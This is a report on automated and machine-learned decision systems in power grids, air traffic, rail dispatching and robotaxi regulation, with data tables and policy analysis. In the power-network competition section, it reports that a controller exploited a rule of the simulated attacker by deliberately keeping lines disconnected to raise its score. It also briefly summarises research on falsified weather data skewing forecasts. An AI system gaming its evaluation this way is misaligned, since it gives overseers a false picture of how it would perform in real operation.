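No grid operator is known to let a learned system switch lines or start power stations on its own, and no air traffic authority is known to let one keep aircraft apart. Even advice is new in some control rooms. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and help operators decide faster. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which recommends ways to relieve an overloaded network, as one of the first AI-based advisers in a transmission control room. (AI-based doesn't always mean learned.)

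### From a forecast to a price

A grid stores little energy, so its operator has to match supply to demand at every moment. In a typical electricity market, a forecast affects supply in four steps:

1. The day before, models predict demand and renewable output for each hour. The difference is what other power stations must supply.
2. An optimisation program chooses the cheapest set of stations that can do this. Some need hours to start, so the choice can't wait.
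3. The operator also pays for reserves, meaning stations that can raise their output within minutes. It sets the amount to cover ordinary forecast errors and the sudden loss of a large station.
4. On the day, the operator adjusts output every few minutes. The most expensive station it needs usually sets the price for all of them.

If the demand forecast is too high, customers pay for power stations that nobody needed. If it is too low, the operator uses its reserves, then buys whatever its neighbours can spare, and finally cuts customers off.

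### One forecast error at three operators

Suppose three neighbouring operators each expect to supply 20,000 MW at the daily peak. Their forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 MW, and each operator keeps 1,000 MW in reserve. Alone, each would run short on about 2.3 days a year. If they can lend each other power freely, they run short only when their combined error exceeds 3,000 MW. The correlation formula for fleets gives the frequency of these shortfalls.

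| Correlation between the operators' errors | How often the three run short together |
|---|---|
| 0 | Once in about 370 years |
| 0.5 | Once in 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.3 days a year |
| 1 | 2.3 days a year |

Lending doesn't help when all three make the same error. Suppose they use the same weather service, it misses a cold front, and each needs 1,500 MW more than it expected. Each is still 500 MW short after using its reserves, so none has anything to lend. If only one had made the error, its neighbours could have covered the shortage four times over.

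These numbers are invented. Real operators know that the same weather affects them all and can hold more reserves to prepare for it, but they may not know how similar their forecasting models are.

### Forecasting through the 2020 lockdowns

When governments closed businesses in spring 2020, electricity demand changed within days. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested several ways to adapt demand forecasts to the change. All three researchers worked for the French electricity company EDF. Their original model forecast demand by adding up the separate effects of temperature, weekday, time of year and recent demand, which it had learned from data up to August 2019. The table gives average forecast errors.

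| Method | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Original model with changes copied from Italy | Not used | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Continual updating, with the lockdown date supplied | Not used | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted mix of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

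The updating method kept the effects the model had learned but rescaled them as new demand figures arrived. It also relied partly on people to supply the date of the lockdown. Without that date, it adapted more slowly, so its error in the first month was 3.66% instead of 2.73%.

Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers also applied the Italian changes to the French model. This version had the lowest typical error over the first two days, 1,984 MW compared with 3,005 MW for the original model. The Italian changes later became misleading because demand recovered sooner in Italy than in France.

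Forecasting demand as if every day were a Saturday worked poorly by itself, but it underestimated demand while the other methods overestimated it. Adding it to the combined forecast cut the error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. A weak method can therefore improve a combined forecast if its errors differ from those of the other methods.

The researchers used recorded temperatures, so forecasts made on the day would have been somewhat less accurate. During the first few weeks of the real lockdown, experts had to correct the model's forecasts by hand.

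The COVID-19 pandemic affected grid operators' own demand forecasts unevenly. According to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), California's operator overestimated demand by 1.28% in April 2019 and by 5.39% a year later. Germany's forecasts went from a 3.51% underestimate to a 2.49% overestimate, a smaller error. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that data on people's movements improved neural network forecasts more than electricity prices or case counts did.

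This shift was easier to manage than it might have been, for two reasons. Forecasters mostly overestimated demand, which is less dangerous than underestimating it, and they could soon check their forecasts against metered use. When a robotaxi handles an unfamiliar junction badly, there is no such check unless someone reviews the recording.

### Extreme cold and data centres

A cold spell can push demand above what planners expected, which is more dangerous than demand falling below it. In February 2021, demand in Texas reached 69 GW, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 GW and an extreme case of 67 GW (Kroposki, 2025, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*). Millions of people lost power, and wholesale prices hit the legal cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour. However, the extreme case was a planning scenario, not the output of a learned model, and most of the shortage arose because power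 stations and gas supplies had frozen, so a perfect demand forecast would not have prevented the blackouts.

Data centres are a newer source of unexpected changes in electricity demand. In July 2024, a faulty line in northern Virginia caused several brief voltage dips, and data centres switched about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup supplies almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, later reviewed the event. The cause was similar protective settings at many sites, not machine learning. However, a forecasting model trained on demand from homes and offices would have no examples of so much demand disappearing within seconds.

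### False weather data

In 2019, Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang showed in simulation that an attacker could push electricity demand forecasts up or down by altering only the temperatures a forecaster received from an online weather service. The attacker didn't need to know how the forecasting model worked. In the simulations, the altered forecasts raised costs and, in some cases, left customers without power.

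This demonstration used research models, and a real control room has other protections. Staff can compare several weather services, and they will notice a wrong forecast when real demand departs from it. By then it may be too late to start a slow-starting power station, so the reserves have to cover the difference. An attack on a weather service that several operators use would also give them all the same error, as in the bottom row of the table for the three operators.

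### Learning to run a power network

Researchers have also tried giving learned systems direct control of simulated grids. The French transmission operator RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The main method in these competitions is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the program cannot be allowed to practise on a real grid.

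*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which had more than 300 participants. Each program had to run a simulated power network for a week in five-minute steps, through maintenance and sudden line failures. It could change power stations' output or redirect power along other lines by rearranging the connections inside substations. The run ended if any customers lost power. Doing nothing scored 0, finishing the week scored 80, and a program could earn up to 20 more by reducing energy losses.

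A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both parts of the competition. It scored 59.26 in the part with deliberate attacks on lines and 51.06 in the part with unfamiliar mixes of energy sources. In nine of the 24 test weeks with attacks, no program lasted the full week, and almost all of these weeks were in winter, when demand is high. With unfamiliar mixes, there were seven weeks that no program finished, all with renewable shares of 27% or 32%. The training data covered shares from 10% to 30%, so only the 32% weeks were outside that range. No program earned any points for reducing losses.

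The winning scores overstate how much learning added. A simple program that simulated up to 200 listed actions scored 49.32 with the unfamiliar mixes, less than two points behind Baidu. All ten of the best programs in each part, including those that used reinforcement learning, also simulated an action before taking it.

According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later edition of the competition, in 2021, rewarded programs for raising an alarm about the right part of the network, but limited how much of the operators' attention they could use. The programs had to balance missed dangers against false alarms, as a robotaxi's monitor does.

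### A good controller with no learned rule

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in this year's competition, a controller that chooses its actions without machine learning. It uses standard power-flow equations to find promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. It made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, well within the five-minute limit.

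The team had tried adding learned parts to earlier versions. A model that proposed extra actions made no detectable difference, and the best model for ranking actions only matched the hand-written formula. A model that chose actions directly got worse with training. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say these results apply only to the models they tested, so other teams might still do better with learning.

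Simulating actions before taking them helped. One optimisation program, used alone, completed only 70 of 764 practice weeks, while a controller that did nothing completed 152. The full controller completed 706 when it used the same program but simulated its suggestions before acting on them, and 631 without the program.

The controller also exploited a rule of the competition. The simulated attacker gives up if one of its possible targets in a region is already disconnected, so the controller deliberately kept one such line out of service in each region. When the team stopped the controller from opening those lines, the number of attacks rose from 62 to 2,378, and completed weeks fell from 706 to 679. On a real grid, disconnecting a line wouldn't stop a storm from damaging others, and the disconnected line might be needed.

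The result is still far from what a control room would require, since the controller lost 19 of the 208 weeks, or about one in eleven. The competition is probably much harsher than a normal week, because an attack is due in each of three regions about every 32 hours. But the controller sees the whole simulated network accurately, while real operators must work with faulty measurements. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) warned that methods for these competitions were often partly tuned to the competition, and the disconnected lines are a good example.

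### Route advice for American air traffic

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun to use machine-learned predictions across the United States. Its Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories system, or SMART, uses about 200 data sources to predict congestion and suggest better routes and departure times. It advises traffic managers, who plan flows across the country, while air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use a similar tool from Air Space Intelligence, the company that makes SMART.

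The FAA started using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation, it extended the system to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic, House Democrats said in a letter described in MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that validation was still under way and that SMART was separate from the systems controllers use. Bedford named no benchmarks when a congressman asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand.

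The published results are limited. Davis gives the FAA's figures for the Washington trial in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* SMART helped reroute about 180 flights, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and about 30 hours saved in total. The FAA figures don't show how many suggestions staff rejected or whether the changes delayed other flights.

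Staff at an operations centre review SMART's suggestions before they reach controllers, and local facilities can refuse them. The controllers' union, whose members would have to catch the system's mistakes, told NPR that it had not been involved in the design, testing or implementation (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). In October, House Democrats asked for an audit, partly because they feared SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information (MeriTalk). Davis describes SMART as predictive, not generative, so it shouldn't invent text as a chatbot can, but its predictions can still be wrong.

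A nationwide halt to departures on 13 November, three days after the expansion, raised the question of whether SMART was to blame. *FAA AI Tool Launches Days Before 4,000-Flight Ground Stop* (Blake, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and the developer denied any connection and blamed overloaded communications switches. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said his department was still investigating whether the AI had contributed, though only one small news site reports this. The timing alone is weak evidence against SMART, because communications failures can stop flights without AI being involved. On the day SMART started, the FAA paused flights across the Northeast after a construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

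### Software in the trainee controllers' exam

Researchers in Britain are testing whether software could do an air traffic controller's job. In Project Bluebird, the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built a digital twin, a detailed simulation of British airspace. Programs then took exams in the simulation similar to those that trainee controllers take.

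*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports two rounds of exams in 2025, with three half-hour runs for each program. In January, assessors rated one program unsatisfactory in all four skills tested. By August, it was satisfactory in three and close to a pass. That program followed written rules, and the others used optimisation. The project has also built reinforcement learning agents, but they were not tested in these rounds.

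In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS explained one early failure. The team had to limit how far ahead the program planned so that it could keep up with the exam, and the program then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power and thought the underlying method was sound.

In a later rehearsal, an agent directed recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above, according to Aerospace America. The partners planned live trials for 2026, but no results appear to be public. The digital twin's first practical use was to select trainee controllers, which NATS (2026) says it did in autumn 2025.

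Operation Blue Skies, a trial over the Atlantic this winter and next, will use AI models to find small altitude changes that avoid climate-warming contrails. ATI says that crews and controllers will arrange the changes through their normal channels.

### Train dispatching in Germany

Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, uses machine-learned models to predict when trains will arrive. heise online's *Forecasting machine* reports about 150 million such forecasts a day. A wrong forecast misinforms passengers, but the forecasts don't control the trains.

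When trains compete for the same track, DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant, ADA-PMB, recommends every minute which should go first. It covers four busy regions, and people make the final decision, according to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*. Machine learning plays a small part. As Deutsche Bahn's *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo* (2024) explains, an optimisation program minimises total delay, and learned models give it hints that help it find an answer faster. A bad hint should therefore lead to a late or mediocre recommendation, not one that breaks the program's written constraints.

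Deutsche Bahn claims that its AI scheduling tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in a year on the suburban networks of Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich (Pitane Blue, 2023). That is a modest benefit, about 160 minutes a day across three large networks. It's hard to say how far to trust the figure without knowing how the company estimated the avoided delays.

### How limited authority contains a mistake

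If SMART suggests a bad route, its operations centre or a local facility can refuse it. If neither does, controllers still keep the aircraft apart, and airliners carry a separate system that warns pilots of an impending collision. On a railway, the interlocking (the logic that controls points and signals) won't clear two trains onto the same stretch of track, whatever plan the dispatcher has accepted. On a grid, reserves absorb an ordinary forecast error, and relays disconnect a line before it is damaged.

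These barriers work best against accidents and do less to prevent delays. A poor forecast could still lead traffic managers to send hundreds of flights around a storm that never arrives. Human checks are also not always independent, since a second reviewer who just trusts the first adds no protection. Traffic managers could also lose the skill of planning routes themselves, as airline pilots lost navigation skills.

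Protective equipment can spread a failure. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. In April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first large loss of generation, too fast for control-room operators to stop the collapse.

### Time, safe stops and cascades

| Decision | Time to correct a mistake | Safe stop | How trouble spreads |
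|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi driving | Often under a second | Usually, but the car may block a road | Along streets, over minutes |
| Next-day grid forecast | Hours | None | Into reserves and prices, over hours |
| Control of an overloaded grid | Seconds to minutes | None | Across a country, sometimes in seconds |
| Air traffic planning | Minutes to hours | On the ground only | As delays, over hours |
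| Train dispatching | Minutes | Usually, on the track | As delays, over hours |

The differences in the table explain much of why some sectors rely more on machine-learned decisions than others. A robotaxi has to act too quickly for a remote human to approve each decision, so its operator can't limit it to giving advice. However, a single car can usually stop. Air traffic and rail planning leave time to ask a person, and planes can meanwhile wait at the gate or trains at a signal, though aircraft already in the air need somewhere to land.

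A power grid cannot stop safely the way a car can pull over. Cutting off customers is sometimes the safest choice, but it is also the harm that operators are trying to prevent, and restarting a grid after a total collapse can take most of a day. Learned models suit next-day forecasting fairly well because operators have hours to notice a mistake and reserves to cover it. A learned system controlling the grid directly would have as little time to react as one driving a car, with no safe way to stop. A controller that still fails in one simulated week in eleven is not ready for direct control.

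## Official assessments and the rules that followed

Although a regulator can order companies to hand over records that outsiders never get, and so should be better informed than a journalist, it still works mostly from what companies give it. Before this year, the California DMV knew about robotaxis stuck in traffic only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

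### California's rules of April 2026

Until April 2026, the DMV could act against a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. When Cruise's cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the agency had to negotiate a voluntary cut of half the fleet. The rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 let it order such a cut itself. It can also require a person in the car or restrict the roads, weather or hours in which a company operates, as it did with its freeway order against Waymo in November.

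The rules also require a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that a late draft let the agency consult outside experts on safety cases. This would make the agency less dependent on the company's own interpretation of the evidence.

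The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must now answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to the instruction, so a company could meet it even if one of its cars remained stuck in the area.

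Companies must also report each "immobilization", including how long the car stood in the road, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. The last item directly concerns correlated failure. But the definition covers only cars that someone had to retrieve or drive away. It would have included only about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages in the San Francisco blackout and excluded the rest, no matter how long those cars blocked a lane before driving on.

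Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that this power took effect on 1 July and that companies have 72 hours to respond. The Assembly briefing found no specified penalty. It also noted that police need not send the DMV a copy, so the agency relies on each company to report its own violations.

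### San Francisco's request

In February 2026, SFMTA asked the California Public Utilities Commission to make each company write an emergency plan suited to the size of its driverless fleet, test the plan in exercises with the city, and update it as the fleet or service area grew. The city saw the December blackout mainly as a warning of what could happen after an earthquake, when gas leaks could start fires while stalled cars blocked evacuation routes, and the fleet might be much larger.

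Simulation supports the city's view that the risk grows with the fleet. It also suggests that duties that increase only in proportion to fleet size may be too weak, because doubling the number of stopped cars creates about four times as many pairs that could block a two-lane street.

The commission has not yet answered the request. In August 2025 it opened a rulemaking on passenger service as a successor to its earlier proceeding (California Public Utilities Commission, 2025). *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision by one of its commissioners, deals with exemptions, suspended permits, changes to the operational design domain, airports and purpose-built cars, but has no section on disaster planning. The proposal had no legal force when Baker issued it in September, and the commission could not vote on it before 8 October.

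In August, the commission allowed Waymo to expand across 18 counties, more than tripling its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). Waymo said the expansion would be gradual, but the state approved the larger area before deciding how emergency duties should grow with it.

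Cities have continued to ask for tougher rules. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary in July to request standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides on Waymo's cars had not worked as designed during the 4 July gridlock. Bryant Walker Smith told the station that keeping robotaxis away from big events could only be a short-term answer, because hospital staff and night cleaners still have to travel. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports similar calls from local transport officials in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

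### How many remote assistants should a fleet have?

The California legislature has gone further than the commission with SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2028. The legislature's stated reason is that stalled cars directly threaten traffic safety and delay ambulances, firefighters and police (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246*, 2026).

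The bill originally required one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger cars. An amendment eased this to one for every five, according to a California Legislature analysis, and the official digest of the signed law mentions no ratio. Waymo has roughly 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026), so the original ratio would have required about 400 people on duty and the amended one about 240. In February, Waymo had about 70 people on duty for its entire fleet.

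The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* reasonably objected that a fixed ratio of assistants to cars ignores how often cars ask for help. If each car makes a one-minute request every two hours, an assistant responsible for five cars is busy about 4% of the time. But if each car in a blackout asks for help after every 30 minutes of driving, and each request takes three minutes, the company needs one assistant for every 11 cars just to keep up. A staffing rule based on requests per hour would therefore protect a city only if it were based on demand in the worst hour.

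The signed law takes a similar approach. A company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in its own hazard analysis and planning, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. Both duties should grow with the fleet. However, the company calculates the maximum itself, and one that never considers a citywide blackout will choose a number that is easy to meet. A blackout can also cause a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control, and the staffing duty lapses when such a failure cuts a car's connection.

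When a "fleetwide emergency or system failure" may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency response, the law also requires a company to tell local authorities immediately where its cars are and what state they are in. A June draft defined such an event as anything that affects, or could affect, several vehicles running on the same software, communications or navigation, which is close to the definition of a common cause. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) warned that this definition could overwhelm emergency staff with notices about minor incidents, and suggested setting a minimum number, proportion or density of affected cars. Density seems the best of these, because ten stopped cars at one junction matter more than ten spread across Los Angeles.

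### China, the United Nations and Washington

China has drafted a stricter rule for lost connections. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days after the Wuhan stoppage, reports that a draft mandatory national standard requires an automated vehicle to respond reasonably with its onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The vehicle may not leave the problem to remote staff. The article attributes the stoppage to a lost link to Baidu's cloud platform but gives no source. The drafters finished the version for approval on 16 June, so the standard was not yet in force then.

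A United Nations working party agreed a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle-rules forum for a vote in June. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and reports on cars already in service. A UN regulation usually takes at least six months to come into force after adoption. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so cars would not need UN approval to drive there.

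American federal action has been milder. In July, NHTSA told operators to find a solution after identifying "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, as Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports. That was a request and set no binding standard. Congress may also limit what states can do. At a hearing described by Senator Cortese's office, panellists warned that the proposed SELF DRIVE Act could strip states of their authority over automated vehicles. (Dave Cortese wrote SB 1246, so his office has a side in this dispute.)

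### What a test of one car can show

Vehicle approval traditionally means testing a sample and applying the result to every copy. This works for brakes, because if one car stops in 40 metres, ten thousand identical cars should each stop in about the same distance. But testing a sample can't predict how long a car will wait for remote help, because that depends on how many other cars are waiting.

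Suppose a company completes a 50,000-mile test in ten days by driving 50 cars 100 miles a day each. If a citywide failure occurs on one day in 1,000, the test has a 1% chance of including one. Even if it does, five assistants could handle all 50 cars at the blackout rate of requests, while a fleet of 4,000 would need about 364. The test would therefore not reveal a shortage of assistants for the larger fleet, even if the cars were identical.

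Testing one car can help prevent a fleet-wide failure. An inspector could cut a car's connection and watch whether it gets out of traffic by itself. If every car can do that, a cloud outage need not leave a hundred of them in the road. An ordinary vehicle test under the Chinese draft could therefore reduce the shared risk that the draft targets, but it would not help if a bad update crashed the onboard computer.

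California's safety case covers operations as well as vehicles, so the DMV could use it to ask about a whole fleet. The best evidence would come from an exercise in which a company loses a remote centre or a mobile network and has to clear its cars from the streets. San Francisco's proposed tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency, would be cheaper but would show only what people expect to happen.

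### Rules for grids, aircraft and control rooms

Grid operators already follow a rule of this kind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's mandatory standards require them to hold reserves at least as large as the most severe single loss they plan for, usually a big power station or line. The requirement grows with the largest shared point of failure, regardless of the operator's average record or whether a learned model produced the demand forecast. A similar rule for roads would require a robotaxi company to prepare for the loss of its biggest shared service. The grid rule does not directly protect against several operators making the same forecast error.

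The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, because a failure there could endanger people on a large scale. Providers of such systems will need risk management, logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and robustness. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They probably won't apply to an ordinary demand forecast, since the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains mainly to their own safety laws.

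In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes such as power stations. They advised operators to understand the risks before adopting AI, keep people responsible for decisions, and build in ways for systems to fail safely. The guidance is not binding. It is well suited to grids, where most learned systems still only advise, but it gives operators little help in estimating how much forecasting error several of them might share.

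The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published detailed proposals on trustworthy AI for consultation in November 2025. They cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and include requirements for how developers manage training data, define operating conditions and explain outputs to users. This limited scope fits how aviation uses these systems now, but it does not cover how the agency would approve a system that replaced a pilot or controller.

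Structured assessments of risk across infrastructure have so far been weak. In December 2024, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the first round of agency assessments of AI in critical infrastructure. The agencies had listed uses and possible dangers, but none had fully measured risk by combining an event's likelihood with the harm it would do. Their assessments therefore don't show whether forecasting errors pose a greater risk than, say, robotaxi stoppages.

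The Assembly briefing cites a 2026 poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The briefing doesn't give the sample size. Such a poll measures public confidence, which may have little to do with crash rates.

### Which rules address which risk

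| Risk | Main rules | Status | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | California's safety case and limits on roads and weather | Adopted April 2026 | Conditions that neither the company nor the DMV thinks of |
| Opacity | California's reports and demands for information; EU logging duties | California's adopted April 2026; EU duties from December 2027 | Why a learned model chose an action |
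| Correlated failure | China's requirement to cope without a connection; SB 1246's notices | Draft in June 2026; July 2028 | Faulty updates that stop the onboard software |
| Growth | The DMV's power to cut fleets; SB 1246's staffing and capacity duties | Adopted April 2026; July 2028 | An independent estimate of the worst surge |

The rules California has already put into effect mostly help the state respond after something has gone wrong. The DMV can shrink a fleet that has caused trouble, but that power doesn't make a company prepare as it grows.

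### Cost, confidentiality and delay

Some of the companies' objections are reasonable. Robotaxis need exemptions from rules written for taxis with drivers, and Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen asked the utilities commission to let the exemptions last as long as the permit. Waymo opposed having to attest every year that its arrangements were still equivalent, while Zoox opposed any attestation. Baker's proposal largely adopts the companies' position, on the grounds that nobody had contested the exemptions and no safety problem had appeared. Some of the exemptions cover equipment such as windscreen wipers and mirrors on driverless cars, so annual paperwork would add cost but little safety.

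Waymo's claim of confidentiality is harder to defend. San Francisco cannot see the records of where and how long each Waymo stopped during the blackout, because the company claimed they were confidential. Waymo argued that experts would have to review the stops by hand to interpret them. That concern is fair, since reporters misread the published total, but the city offered to do the review jointly. The city also asked for a standing list of data that the commission would presume to be public, because ride-hailing companies had fought over similar claims for more than a decade.

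Under the compromise in SB 1246, companies send the DMV data every quarter and the agency publishes summary statistics. Quarterly totals could still hide the clusters of stops that matter most to a city. A total of forty would not show whether the stops were a nuisance spread over three months or an emergency around a hospital in one evening.

Delaying driverless cars and delaying the rules for them both carry risks. A staffing rule that needlessly kept safer cars off the road would lead to more injuries. Waymo and Zoox have said they will comply with SB 1246, which suggests that they find the final version acceptable. But the law doesn't take effect until July 2028. If Waymo meets its reported target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, its fleet will be five times its present size before the law applies.
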